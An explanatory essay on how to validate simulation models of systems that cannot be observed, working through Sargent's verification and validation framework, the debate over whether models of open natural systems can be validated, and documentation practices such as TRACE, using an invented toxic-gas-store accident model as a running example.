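# Validating models of systems that cannot be observed

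## What does it mean to validate a model of a system that cannot be observed?

Validating a model means finding out whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. The usual method is to compare the model with the system it represents. *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2016) reproduces a typical case, a simulation of a hospital. The hospital's recorded average over 24 weeks fell within the range of 24-week averages that the simulation produced, which counted in the model's favour.

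Many models have no data for such a comparison. Engineers model plants that nobody has built, safety analysts model accidents that have never happened, and some researchers now model catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Users of these models often have to make decisions before any data arrive, and they still need to know roughly how far to trust the output.

The vocabulary for the problem comes from simulation research, where it took time to settle. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, recall that researchers in the 1960s used "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, sometimes with the meanings swapped. A much-cited 1967 article with "Verification" in its title is about validation. In 1974 the US Congress asked the General Accounting Office, its audit body, to find out whether the government's computer models were correct,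 partly because a plan for national energy independence had used simulations. In 1981 Robert Sargent of Syracuse University, then doing research for the US Air Force, published a diagram of model development that is still in use.

### The gas store and Sargent's diagram

An invented accident model helps to show what the terms mean. A store of toxic gas stands beside a town; the store, the town and all the numbers are fictitious. Gas leaks from the store 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An alarm should then bring someone to close a valve, but it fails in 5% of leaks. The wind blows towards the town 20% of the time. The model counts a disaster when gas leaks, the alarm fails and the wind blows towards the town, so the expected number of disasters in a year is

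0.1 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001,

or one disaster in 1,000 years.

The diagram in Sargent's (2013) *Verification and validation of simulation models* joins three things in a ring. The first is the target system, the real or proposed thing that the model represents. Sargent calls it the "problem entity" and allows it to be a policy, a situation or an idea as well as a machine. In the example, it is the store with its alarm, its staff and the air over the town. The second is the conceptual model, which describes that system in mathematics, logic or diagrams for a particular study. Here it consists of three conditions and the rule that a disaster requires all three. The third is the computerized model, which is the conceptual model turned into a program, perhaps one that draws random leaks over a million simulated years and counts the disasters.

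Each link in the ring has its own check. Verification checks the link between the conceptual model and the program, that is, whether the programmer implemented the description correctly. A run of a million years should produce about 1,000 disasters, and a result of 100 would suggest that someone had typed 0.5% instead of 5%.

Conceptual model validation links the description to the target system by checking whether the theories and assumptions are correct and whether the representation is reasonable for its purpose. Multiplying the three numbers assumes that alarm failures are independent of the wind. If the storms that blow towards the town also cut the alarm's power, the product is too low, even though the program would still pass verification. In the worst case, every alarm failure falls on a day when the wind blows towards the town, and the rate becomes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one disaster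 in 200 years.

Operational validation, the last step in the ring, means checking whether the program's output is accurate enough for the model's purpose, over the conditions in which people will use it. For the gas store, that would mean comparing the model's disaster rate with the real one. Data validity, in the middle of the ring, means that the data for building, testing and running the model are adequate and correct. The 5% might be wrong for the store, for instance, if it came from bench tests of new alarms, because the store's alarm is twenty years old. A team goes round the ring several times, and Sargent asks for verification and validation to be repeated after every change to the model.

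A model can be verified without being validated. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026) describes a simulator of air quality and its automatic control in a building. The software passed every automated check of its implementation, but a separate plausibility audit found carbon dioxide levels with a median near 893 parts per million and a maximum above 8,000. The model could also produce negative concentrations of fine dust, which are physically impossible. The paper therefore compares the controllers' performance only inside the simulator and makes no claim about the air in a real building.

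### Valid for what, where and how closely

Sargent treats a model's validity as relative to its purpose. If a model is meant to answer several questions, its validity has to be determined for each of them.

Suppose a town council and an insurer both use the gas-store model, which gives a disaster rate of 0.001 a year. The council will tolerate the store if disasters come less than once in 100 years, a rate of 0.01 a year, so it would still decide correctly if the true rate were almost ten times the model's. The insurer, who calculates a premium from the model's rate, might tolerate an error of only 0.0002 in either direction. Sargent et al. call such a tolerance the acceptable range of accuracy, meaning the range within which the difference between the model's output and the system's output must lie. If *D* is the model's disaster rate minus the store's real rate, the council can accept any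 *D* between −0.009 and 0.001. The insurer needs *D* to be between −0.0002 and 0.0002, so the same model could be valid for the council but not for the insurer.

Sargent wants this range fixed before or very early in development. A team that chose the range after seeing the output could always make it wide enough for the model to pass.

A model is also valid only over a domain, the set of conditions for which it is intended. The gas-store figures describe one store with its present alarm, so they do not support conclusions about a store with two tanks. A model is invalid if it is not accurate enough under even one set of conditions in its domain, but success under many sets does not guarantee that it is valid throughout the domain.

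### What goes missing when the system is not observable

Which methods a team can use for operational validation depends mainly on whether the target system is observable. Sargent calls a system observable if "it is possible to collect data on the operational behaviour of the problem entity". The definition is about behaviour, so the gas store is not observable if nobody can collect data on disasters, even if an inspector has the store's drawings, the valve's data sheet and the staff rota.

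Sargent combines this distinction with one between subjective approaches, which rely on people's judgement, and objective approaches, which use a mathematical procedure or statistical test.

| Approach | Observable system | Non-observable system |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Comparison with the system using graphs; exploring the model's behaviour | Exploring the model's behaviour; comparison with other models |
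| Objective | Comparison with the system using statistical tests and procedures | Comparison with other models using statistical tests |

"Exploring the model's behaviour" means examining whether the directions and sizes of the model's output are reasonable, including how the output responds when someone varies the inputs. The right-hand column contains no comparisons with the system, only the model itself, other models, and the people who judge them. It still has an objective cell, but "objective" there describes only the arithmetic of the test, because the test compares the model with another model.

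A statistical test of a model against data from its system has two error probabilities. Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk and the chance of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk, and he considers it extremely important to keep the user's risk small. A test against another model also has error probabilities, but they concern agreement with that other model, so without data from the gas store, nobody can calculate the risk of accepting a wrong model of it.

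Comparing a model with the system can reveal that the system does not work as described. In the early 1970s, Harold Anderson, a doctoral student of Sargent's, simulated an experimental interactive computer at IBM's Watson Research Center and plotted the simulation's output against measurements from the machine. The two differed because the simulation followed the job-scheduling rule in the machine's description, while the machine followed another rule. Sargent and Balci trace the difference to a programming error in the machine's operating system. Inspecting the simulation probably could not have revealed this error, since the simulation was faithful to the description and an expert who knew the description would presumably have approved it.

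Conceptual model validation also suffers when the system cannot be observed, because it too relies on data. Sargent recommends testing a model's assumptions statistically on data from the target system, for example the assumption that arrivals in a queue follow a particular random pattern. In a second, more detailed diagram, he adds "system theories", which are accounts of how the system works that researchers test by experimenting on it. Where the system does not exist, or where experiments on it are impossible or too expensive, nobody can validate these theories, and they "remain as proposed system theories". A team may still build on them, but its conceptual model can then be perfectly consistent with an untested theory.

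Sargent does not conclude that validation has to stop. He recommends exploring the model's output as thoroughly as possible and comparing it with other valid models where there are any. But he puts a limit on the result. People who model a non-observable system, a situation he describes as common, can usually not expect to reach an "extremely high degree of confidence" in their model. The 2016 tutorial repeats the sentence almost unchanged and drops the word "extremely", which makes the limit stricter: a high degree of confidence is now usually out of reach. The stricter version was arguably Sargent's view already, since the 2013 article states in its discussion of data that without data on behaviour "high model confidence usually cannot be obtained". Neither text puts a number on the limit, and the "usually" leaves room for exceptions that neither describes. (Whether such a model can count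 as validated at all is a separate dispute, and an older one.)

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of work under these conditions. It simulates the companies, evaluators, customers, funders and regulators around AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their systems, to explore what happens if the test questions and their weighting stay secret. The paper sorts its evidence under Sargent's four checks, and under operational validation it lists an artificial shock to the simulated market, a run without safety incidents, a comparison of two ways of driving the simulated actors, a swap between three language models and a simpler fitted model. These all examine the simulation or its variants, and none compares the output with data from the real market. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than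 predictions, which fits this evidence.

### Why a system may be out of reach

Systems become unobservable for different reasons, and the reason matters because it affects what evidence might still turn up.

The simplest reason a system cannot be observed is that it does not exist yet. Shoaib, Tako and Rahimifard (2026), in *A Hybrid Discrete-Event and Agent-Based Simulation Approach to Model Circular Supply Chains*, modelled how nine British hospitals might replace disposable scissors for keyhole surgery with remanufactured or reusable ones. No such supply chain is running, so they could not compare the model of it with historical data. Instead, they asked experts in the trade to review the structure and the results, and did simplified runs whose outcome they could predict. Their base case was a system that does exist, the present supply chain, in which hospitals burn the scissors after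 one operation. Their account of validation mentions no comparison with that system either.

When the event of interest is very rare, we can observe the system running but hardly ever see the event. Suppose the gas store has operated for 30 years without a disaster. If the model's rate of 0.001 a year is right, the chance of this record is about 97%. If the true rate is 0.01, the point at which the council would no longer tolerate the store, the chance is still about 74%. The record therefore barely helps us choose between the two rates. Ruling out the higher one at the customary 95% level would take about 300 years without a disaster.

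The same difficulty can arise in a system that produces plenty of data. *Digital twins* are models that engineers keep supplied with measurements from a working machine. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) points out that these measurements cover only the conditions in which the machine operates, while the simulation can cover others. Engineers therefore can't use the measurements to check the model outside those conditions, where somebody may want to use it.

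Sometimes a team could in principle produce the missing data, but the trial would be too dangerous. War is the standard example, since nobody can stage one to check a forecast of its outcome. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, judged that the central models of combat analysis were arguably almost entirely unvalidated and that most could never be adequately validated, but analysts used them anyway.

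When a model covers a long time span, the data will come, but too late for anyone who has to decide now. A repository for high-level nuclear waste has to keep its contents away from groundwater for many thousands of years. Geologists can measure the rock and water around the site today, but the model output that matters concerns a future that none of its present users will see.

Finally, the data may exist but be held by someone else. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports on a project that used large language models to simulate people in crowds, and their communication, for emergency planners. One participant doubted that validation was feasible, because the planners had little access to social media data from earlier emergencies and some important messages might have been sent through private channels. The project turned to a graduation ceremony, a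 recurring event that the planners could observe themselves. Military modellers have long had to work with similar limits on access to data. *A Two-Phased Approach to Model Validation* (Born, 1994) describes a procedure that checks a model's components against scientific and technical intelligence, and the assembled model against flight data.

A system can be impossible to observe for several reasons at once. At the gas store, a disaster is too rare to wait for, and nobody may release toxic gas towards a town as a test. Parts of the system can still be observed. Leaks happen about once every ten years, staff can test the alarm on any working day, and a weather vane shows the wind direction.

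## Can such a model be validated at all?

Some researchers hold that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, even if people can observe the system. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) give the best-known statement of this view in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were worried about models that support public decisions, and they found claims of "verified" and "validated" models particularly common in work on Yucca Mountain, Nevada, where the US government was considering a repository for high-level nuclear waste.

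They use "verify" to mean demonstrating that a model is true, whereas Sargent means only that the program implements the conceptual model correctly. They take validation to be weaker, more like checking a contract or an argument for flaws, and would allow the word for a general-purpose computer code. They object to applying it to results for a particular site. The US Department of Energy, for example, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which they consider impossible even in theory.

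### Open systems and partial confirmation

Oreskes and colleagues argue that we can prove a statement of the form "if p, then q" only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can interfere, and that only formal structures such as mathematical proofs are closed. In their example, a researcher says that she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, and a colleague finds that she is out. Her statement looks false, but she had meant it and left only because her mother had died, so the statement was incomplete.

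A groundwater model is open because it requires the porosity and conductivity of the rock in every block of the model. A block may be many metres across, while the geologists' samples are much smaller, and drilling enough holes to measure every block could change the properties of the rock. The gas-store model is also open, because its three conditions leave out the possibility that a lorry crashes into the tank and releases gas that no valve can stop.

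Researchers also need assumptions about the inputs, the instruments and the processes they have neglected to get a prediction from a model. Philosophers call these auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, it is often unclear whether the main idea or an auxiliary hypothesis is wrong. If the gas store had three disasters in ten years, an inspector might blame the 5% figure, the assumption of independence or the weather data.

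A successful prediction creates a worse problem, because other models may predict the same thing. For example, the gas-store model gives 0.001 disasters a year if alarm failures are independent of the wind, and 0.005 if they always coincide with a wind towards the town. The probability of thirty years without a disaster is 97% in the first case and 86% in the second, so the record fits both versions.

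Errors can also cancel out. Suppose that gas really leaks 0.2 times a year and the alarm fails in 2.5% of leaks. The model has both numbers wrong, but its disaster rate of 0.001 a year is right. The errors matter only when someone uses the model to answer a new question, such as how often disasters would happen without an alarm. The model predicts 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, but the true rate is 0.04, or one every 25 years.

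It is a fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its predictions match observations. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. If a researcher works at her desk whenever it rains, finding her there does not show that it is raining, because she may also work there on dry days. A match can still confirm a model by making it more probable, and numerous and varied matches confirm it more. Because confirmation is a matter of degree, Oreskes and colleagues would like modellers to drop affirmative words such as "verified" and "validated" and call a model's performance good, fair or poor.

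The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft had reached a similar verdict two years earlier, that the terms validation and verification have "little or no place in ground-water science" (quoted in Beck, Mulkey and Barnwell, 1994, *Model Validation for Predictive Exposure Assessments*). They thought modellers usually do history matching, adjusting the inputs until the model reproduces past measurements. Some hydrologists hold back part of the measurements to test the model, but Oreskes and colleagues point out that it typically fails, and the modeller then uses the test data to adjust it again. Even a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee good predictions, since errors too small to notice over decades can grow large over the life of a waste repository, and groundwater predictions have often turned out badly.

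Each parameter added to a model of an open system is another number that may be wrong. Many combinations of values may then fit the past equally well, with no indication of which to use for prediction. Modelers may still be tempted to add more, and Beck and colleagues, who were concerned with chemicals so new that nobody had observed them in the environment, describe doing so as a form of insurance against the unknown.

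The argument rules out certainty in all of empirical science, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital simulation that reproduces the hospital's records is no more proven than the gas-store model, but it can get more confirmation. New hospital records arrive every week, and each could show that the simulation is wrong. Nobody has such records of the gas store's disasters, only data on parts of the store.

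### Adequacy for purpose

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replies that people who call validation impossible confuse it with certainty. He also sees little gain in replacing "validate" with "confirm", since dictionaries list the two as synonyms. For him, validation shows that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. The modeller has to state the purpose, criteria and context beforehand, and the result is a yes or no that holds only in that context. Rykiel accepts that nobody can validate the theory inside a model and that a model with the wrong mechanisms may still predict well. The US National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) similarly treats a model as a tool for a task.

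An example from Beck and colleagues shows how much a model's validity depends on the task. A model of the world's population seemed to predict the figure for 2000 well, but it also predicts an infinite population shortly after 2026. Someone who only wanted a figure for 2000 could have used it, as long as they knew where it stopped working.

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) develops the idea in more detail. Parker, a philosopher, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks talk of confirming models can add to it. Most models contain simplifications that their builders know to be false, so it makes little sense to confirm "the model". People who think a good fit has confirmed the model may also trust its other results, for which the fit may be no evidence. She would rather test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

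A model is adequate in a single use if the user achieves the purpose on that occasion. It is adequate in a type of use if users would very likely achieve the purpose whenever they used the model in that way and in those circumstances. Both kinds of adequacy depend on the user as well as the model. If the insurer misread the gas store's 0.001 as a rate per leak, the premium would be a tenth of what it should be, even if nothing was wrong with the model.

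Oreskes and colleagues had already considered the argument that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, which researchers working on Yucca Mountain had made about compliance with federal regulations. They answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. When another hydrologist suggested modifying a performance criterion if the data made it impossible to meet, Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. Sargent's rule that the team should fix the range of accuracy early makes it harder to relax the criterion later, but someone still has to choose the range.

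Validating a model for a purpose faces a more serious problem when the purpose is to predict something nobody can observe. To test adequacy directly, Parker would examine a sample of uses and see how often the model served its purpose. As she points out, scientists do not want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether their model of the spreading radioactivity was accurate enough. Rewording the hypothesis does not solve this problem. If the model's purpose is to tell the council correctly that disasters come less than once in 100 years, it succeeds only if that is true, which we cannot observe. Rykiel's operational validation has the same problem because it involves comparing the model's output with observations.

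Stating the purpose still helps, because some purposes require very little of a model. The council needs the true rate to be below 0.01 a year. Even if every alarm failure coincides with a wind towards the town, the rate is only 0.005, so the council doesn't need to know whether the two are independent. The rate would stay below 0.01 even if the alarm failed in almost 10% of leaks, and staff can check how often it fails by testing it. The insurer needs the rate to within 0.0002, so it still needs to know whether the two are independent. The calculation doesn't help either of them if gas leaks more often than the model assumes, or if the model omits a route to disaster, such as the lorry.

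When a model cannot be tested directly, Parker suggests looking at how it was built, how well its components perform and how well it has done in other cases. Scientists could try the reactor model on other materials in other places, though success over simple terrain might be only weak evidence for a reactor in complex terrain. She also discusses a model by Haasnoot and colleagues for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. They could not test its long-term predictions, so they checked, for example, whether it put past lake levels on the right side of the thresholds for damage, and whether experts and stakeholders found its response to changes in the dikes plausible. After a series of such checks, they concluded that the model was adequate. Parker notes that they did not explain why the checks together were sufficient. She leaves the weighing of such evidence,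 which is most of the work of validating a model of an unobservable system, for further study.

### Hodges and Dewar's conditions

In 1992 James Hodges and James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a report called "Is It You or Your Model Talking?". It sets out when it is possible to validate a model by its predictions. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, restate the four conditions:

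1. People can observe and measure the situation.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It stays constant when conditions that the model does not specify vary.
4. People can collect ample data for predictive tests.

The constancy requirements matter because a test in one year is evidence about another year only if the same causes operate in both.

DeCarolis and colleagues applied the conditions to models that plan an economy's energy supply over several decades, for example by minimising its cost. They found that these models meet only the condition on data. A planner cannot wait 30 years to check a 30-year projection. National priorities and technologies change in the meantime, and the models leave out geopolitical events that can alter the outcome. The models meet the data condition presumably because energy markets produce so much data, but none of it comes from the years that the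 projections cover.

Systems that are out of reach for other reasons fail in different places. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Why the system is out of reach | Can people observe and measure it? | Constant over time? | Constant when unmodelled conditions vary? | Ample data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not exist yet (supply chain for remanufactured scissors) | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
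| The event is too rare (gas store) | Yes, if it happens | Only while the alarm, tank and staff stay the same | Doubtful | No |
| A trial is too dangerous (war) | Only when a war happens | No, weapons and tactics change | No | No |
| The outcome is too far off (waste repository) | Not in time | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not in time |
| Someone else holds the data (crowds in emergencies) | Yes, for the holder | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, with access |

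Only the last of these systems has a realistic chance of meeting all four conditions, and that would require permission. Waiting would not make it possible to validate the repository model, even if somebody could wait that long, because Oreskes and colleagues consider changes in a site's geology almost certain given enough time. The gas store most clearly fails the conditions for lack of data. According to DeCarolis and colleagues, Hodges and Dewar held that an unvalidated model gives insight only into the assertions built into it, not into the actual situation, though Hodges had argued a year earlier that such models still have legitimate uses.

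### What a quiet record is worth

The gas store's 30 years without a disaster look like confirmation, and we can calculate how much confirmation they provide. The probabilities already given for such a record, 97% at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and 74% at 1 in 100, favour the lower risk by

0.97 / 0.74 ≈ 1.3 to 1.

Someone who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should give the lower one a probability of about 57%. Someone who thought the higher risk ten times as likely should still think it more than seven times as likely.

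About 250 years without a disaster would favour the lower risk by 10 to 1. A single disaster would be much stronger evidence than a single year without one. A 30-year record with exactly one disaster would favour the higher risk by almost 8 to 1.

More stores would shorten the wait. Ten stores with 30 quiet years each would favour the lower risk by about 15 to 1, but only if they all have the same risk, and their risks could easily differ because of their tanks, alarms or weather. Also, if stores close after a disaster, every open store has a quiet record whatever its risk, so a survey of open stores would give the council no evidence about that risk.

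Plenty of data from ordinary conditions may not be enough to validate a model for extreme ones. Beven and Lane (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models*, point out that a river model could do well on 95% of the measured flows and still underestimate the largest peaks, which are the ones that matter for flood risk.

### Naylor and Finger's three stages

Simulation researchers began looking for a philosophical basis for validation long before the dispute over groundwater, drawing on rationalism, empiricism and positive economics. Tolk, Diallo and colleagues (2013), in *Epistemology of Modeling and Simulation*, trace the first two to the beginnings of modern science. Descartes, a rationalist, reasoned from mathematical models and gave experiments limited value, while Bacon, an empiricist, wanted to build knowledge only on observation and data collection. In positive economics, which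 Milton Friedman made prominent in the 1950s, economists judge a model by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic.

These positions can lead to different verdicts on the same model. A rationalist could accept the gas-store model without testing it, because it follows from sensible premises. An empiricist would want tests of the alarm first. A follower of positive economics would judge the model only by how well it predicts disasters, and so would have no grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

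In *Verification of Computer Simulation Models* (1967), Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger combined three approaches to validation. As David Lane summarises their procedure in *Validity is a Matter of Confidence* (2015), modellers use rationalist reasoning to choose the variables and parameters, but treat these choices strictly as hypotheses and test them statistically. The final decision on the model's validity depends on its predictions.

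Without output data, modellers can still carry out the whole reasoning stage, but they can test only some of the assumptions, depending on what already exists. At the gas store, inspectors can test the alarm, log leaks, record the wind and find out whether storms cut the alarm's power. For the remanufactured scissors, modellers can measure how many scissors hospitals use today, but not how well a collection network would run, because nobody has set one up. Modellers cannot carry out the prediction stage at all, and since the decision depended on it, they cannot decide whether the model is valid.

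Fishman and Kiviat concluded in 1968 that a model of a hypothetical system cannot be validated at all. Others, in Lane's account, loosened the procedure. Van Horn described validation in 1971 as building an acceptable level of confidence, and he proposed sensitivity testing, in which modellers vary the inputs and watch the output, as a good substitute for empirical tests. It is a poor substitute for the gas store model, because it shows that doubling the alarm's failure rate doubles the disaster rate, but it doesn't show whether 5% is the correct failure rate. Shannon's 1975 version allowed theory, earlier research and intuition as checks on a model's structure, but kept usefulness for prediction as the last stage.

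Tolk and colleagues would presumably deny that anything essential is missing. In their view, modellers always validate against a theory of the system, never the system itself, so if the theory is in a formal language, they can settle validity by mathematical proof. Models of unobservable systems could then be validated in the same way as any others. But a proof that the gas-store model agrees with a theory of alarms is no evidence that the theory fits the store's twenty-year-old alarm. Tolk and colleagues cite Sargent for their claim, but Sargent also asks for comparisons with data from the system itself where they exist.

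The stages that remain are better at rejecting models than at approving them. Beven and Lane, who model rivers, would replace validation with invalidation and ask when a model is unfit for its purpose. One test they suggest is whether the model's predictions overlap at all with the observations once the uncertainties in both are included. That test needs output data, but a model can be rejected without any. The building simulator could produce negative concentrations of dust, which are impossible, so no measurement from a building was needed to show that it was wrong on that point. At the gas store, an inspector who found 20 failures in 100 alarm tests would have to replace the 5% failure rate with 20%. The disaster rate would then be 0.004 a year if alarm failures are independent of the wind. If they are not, it could be as high as 0.02 a year, twice what the council will tolerate.

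## How is a conceptual model validated so that others can trace the judgement?

If the model assumes that the gas store's alarm fails 5% of the time, and an inspector finds that it fails in 20% of her tests, she needs to know where the 5% came from. If an engineer guessed it, her result should replace it. If it came from hundreds of real leaks at similar stores, she may have to ask whether her tests were harsher than a leak. People who validate a conceptual model should therefore record how they reached their verdict as well as the verdict.

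The conceptual model matters more when nobody can observe the system. In *A Generalized Process for the Verification and Validation of Models and Simulation*, Brade (2003) proposes that a team validate the conceptual model against what people know about the system, then mainly check that the formulas and the program agree with it. An error in the conceptual model can survive all these later checks. Data from the system might expose the error at the end, but there is no data on disasters at the gas store.

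### Purpose, assumptions and sources

The team first writes down what the model is for and who will decide whether it is valid. At the gas store, the purpose might be to show the council whether disasters happen less often than once in 100 years. Sargent wants the developers, the sponsor and, if possible, the users to agree on the decision-maker and a minimum set of validation techniques before development starts.

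Next, the team lists the model's elements and assumptions. *Using a Soft Systems Methodology Framework to Guide the Conceptual Modeling Process* (Montevechi and Friend, 2012) describes a sequence that leads to such a list. The modellers try to understand the problem, set objectives, identify the outputs and inputs, and then decide what the model will contain and what it will simplify. Whatever they leave out is also an assumption, because they assume it is not essential.

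Leaving an assumption unstated can have serious consequences. In 1995 the ship *Royal Majesty* strayed 17 miles off course and ran aground near the US coast. Brade recounts that its GPS antenna had malfunctioned and the navigation system had switched to a backup model, which estimated the ship's position without allowing for wind and current. Any sailor could have objected if a list of assumptions had included "wind and current do not move the ship".

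A first list of assumptions is rarely complete. In *Iterative and Incremental Validation of Simulation Conceptual Models*, Çilden, Sezer and colleagues (2023) argue that validation reveals people's tacit assumptions only gradually, and that the people involved then have to negotiate over them. They therefore consider it impractical for most projects to validate a conceptual model in one go.

Each item on the list needs a source. According to the *Guidance on good practice in conducting scientific assessments in animal health*, modellers should document every parameter with its unit, its variability or uncertainty, and its source, which may be an experiment, the literature or an expert's estimate. If modellers cannot study the system directly, Brade accepts other models of it (such as construction plans or prototypes), a related real system, or a postulate based on sound scientific assumptions.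 If the gas store's 5% comes from bench tests of new alarms, its source is a related system. A postulate is a legitimate source as long as modellers record it as a postulate.

### Face validation, walkthroughs and traces

The team then chooses a check for each item. It tests numbers and statistical assumptions against data, where data exist. If the model relies on a theory, Sargent also wants a reviewer to check whether the modellers applied it correctly. For example, a Markov chain assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state. It would misrepresent an alarm that is more likely to fail if it has failed before, unless the model's states include earlier failures.

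For the structure and logic of a conceptual model, Sargent's main techniques are face validation, structured walkthroughs and traces.

In face validation, people who know the system study the flowchart or the equations and say whether they are correct and reasonable for the purpose. At the gas store, a firefighter might object to the rule that a disaster requires wind towards the town, because a heavy gas could flow downhill on a calm day. Face validation is quick and requires no data from the system, but the record of it may contain little more than a name and a verdict. Brade notes that such evidence is only as good as the expert's reputation, and that another expert may well reach a different verdict. (How often experts get such judgements right is a separate question.)

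Brade suggests a more repeatable version, in which the team extracts one aspect of the model and shows the expert only that. For instance, an alarm technician could receive a list of the conditions under which the model assumes the alarm works. The team can file the list with the technician's verdict, and a second technician can later judge the same list. Someone has to make sure the extracts cover every aspect that matters.

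In a structured walkthrough, the developer formally explains the model in detail to a group of peers. When the gas store's modeller reaches 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.20, a colleague can ask why she multiplies, even without knowing anything about gas. She has to answer that she assumes alarm failures are independent of the wind, and the team can add this to the list of assumptions.

In a trace, the reviewers follow one item through each part of the model and through the whole to check whether the logic holds and the model stays accurate enough. Suppose they follow a single leak, starting with its cause. A power cut stops the tank's cooling, the pressure rises, and gas escapes through a relief valve. The alarm runs on the same power supply, so it stays silent, yet its chance of sounding in the model is 95%. The model treats alarm failure as independent of the leak's cause. The firefighter and the colleague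 could both have overlooked this, because the model does not include any causes of leaks.

### Verdict, confidence and revision

After each check, the team records a verdict and how confident it is in that verdict. A team may accept an assumption with low confidence because it has nothing better. Sargent reports that evaluators often express their confidence as low, medium or high, but he doesn't define these words, and one team's "medium" may be another's "low".

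Confidence levels can be given a fixed meaning by tying each one to a kind of evidence. Brade describes a five-level scheme from 1985 for missile simulations. At level 1, the lowest, the team has compared the model's output only with what experts expect. The higher levels require, in order, comparisons with another accepted model, with laboratory measurements of components, with a test rig that connects the real components, and with the real system in operation. Each level also requires everything below it. A reader who sees "level 1" therefore knows that the evidence consists of educated guesses, however confident the experts were.

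If a check reveals an error, the team revises the conceptual model and validates it again. Sargent asks for at least face validation of the conceptual model in every round. Brade's process shows which comparisons to repeat. Three of its 20 steps cover the conceptual model. The team examines the model for internal errors, compares it with the written description of the problem, and compares it with what the sponsor originally needed. The team may have to repeat both comparisons even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if the insurer starts to use the gas-store model, the problem has changed, and the council's approval doesn't cover the new use.

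### Four ways of keeping the record

Sargent recommends documenting all tests in detail and adding summary tables, one for each of his four checks and one for the overall result. The table for the conceptual model covers theories, assumptions and the model's representation of the system. For each, the evaluators state the techniques they used, why they chose them, where to find the supporting report, what they concluded and how confident they are. Underneath, they list strengths and weaknesses and justify an overall conclusion. The reasons for choosing a technique are useful when the system cannot be observed, because a reader can see whether the team relied on face validation for lack of data or because it was easy. But if the team gives all its assumptions a single verdict, a reader can miss a weak one.

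The claim-argument-evidence structure starts from the conclusion. The team states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and writes an argument for why the smaller claims are enough to support it. It keeps dividing claims until it has evidence for each of the smallest ones. Brade describes the structure as part of the International Test Operations Procedure, a standard that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were drafting in 2003 so that they could exchange validation results.

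For the gas store, the overall claim might be that the council can use the model to judge whether disasters happen less than once in 100 years. The smaller claims would concern the leaks, the alarm and the wind. The argument would have to explain why these three are enough, which is true only if they are independent and there is no other route to disaster. A critic who doubts either condition can therefore reject the overall claim even if the evidence for all three numbers is excellent.

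A fixed checklist is the alternative to building a new structure for each model, and Brade sees advantages in both. A checklist lets reviewers compare the examinations of different models, but it is unlikely to be complete for any particular one. A flexible structure can fit the model, but reviewers must check its reasoning again each time. Brade proposes a fixed list for general questions and flexible claims for the details.

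Brade is wary of turning the answers into a score. In one such system, experts rate each item on a list out of 100, and a weighted total combines their ratings. Citing Sargent, he objects that this looks objective but hides a great deal of subjectivity. According to Sargent, people rarely use such scoring models.

Ecologists have developed a longer format. Schmolke, Thorbek and colleagues (2010), in *Ecological models supporting environmental decision making*, proposed a standard document called TRACE, which would open every part of the modelling process to scrutiny. They thought that the lack of good practice might have to do with decision makers who were not involved, modellers who had no incentive to follow good practice, and inconsistent terminology. A TRACE document for a model of salmon and trout in a regulated Swedish river, *Modifying and parameterizing the individual-based model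 inSTREAM for Atlantic salmon*, lists the eight parts of the current version:

1. The problem that the model is meant to address
2. A description of the model
3. An assessment of the data behind it
4. An evaluation of the conceptual model
5. Checks that the program implements the model correctly
6. Checks of the model's output
7. An analysis of the model's behaviour, including its sensitivity to changes
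8. A comparison of the output with independent data

Data count as independent if the modellers did not use them, and preferably did not know them, while developing the model. A team without data from its system may have little or nothing to compare, but it can still evaluate its conceptual model. In *A tiered guide to communicate modelling, not models*, Grimm wants modellers to document, among other things, why they designed the model as they did. He estimates that more than 95% of what modellers do remains undocumented, but gives no source for the figure.

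A team that writes its TRACE document at the end has to reconstruct its reasons from memory. *Towards better modelling and decision support* therefore redefined TRACE in 2014 as a tool for planning and carrying out good modelling practice as well as documenting it. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* recommends that modellers keep a notebook, as laboratory researchers do, and compile the TRACE document from it.

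According to *Building and Applying Quantitative Adverse Outcome Pathway Models for Chemical Hazard*, the European Food Safety Authority's scientific opinion on modelling follows TRACE closely. Elsewhere, modellers often report less than TRACE requires. *The neglected model validation of antimicrobial resistance transmission models* reviewed 170 papers and found 39 that reported both validation and a sensitivity analysis. None of the 39 met all eight TRACE criteria, because none described how the modellers had checked their code. Nearly half gave too little information about the validation process, or none. Some of these modellers may have done the checks without describing them, but a reader cannot tell.

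The length of TRACE documents is also a problem. Grimm says they typically run to 20 to 30 pages and mentions one of 110. *The PAVE pathway* calls the format rich and complete but "intimidating", and points out that nobody has documented its use between modellers and policymakers.

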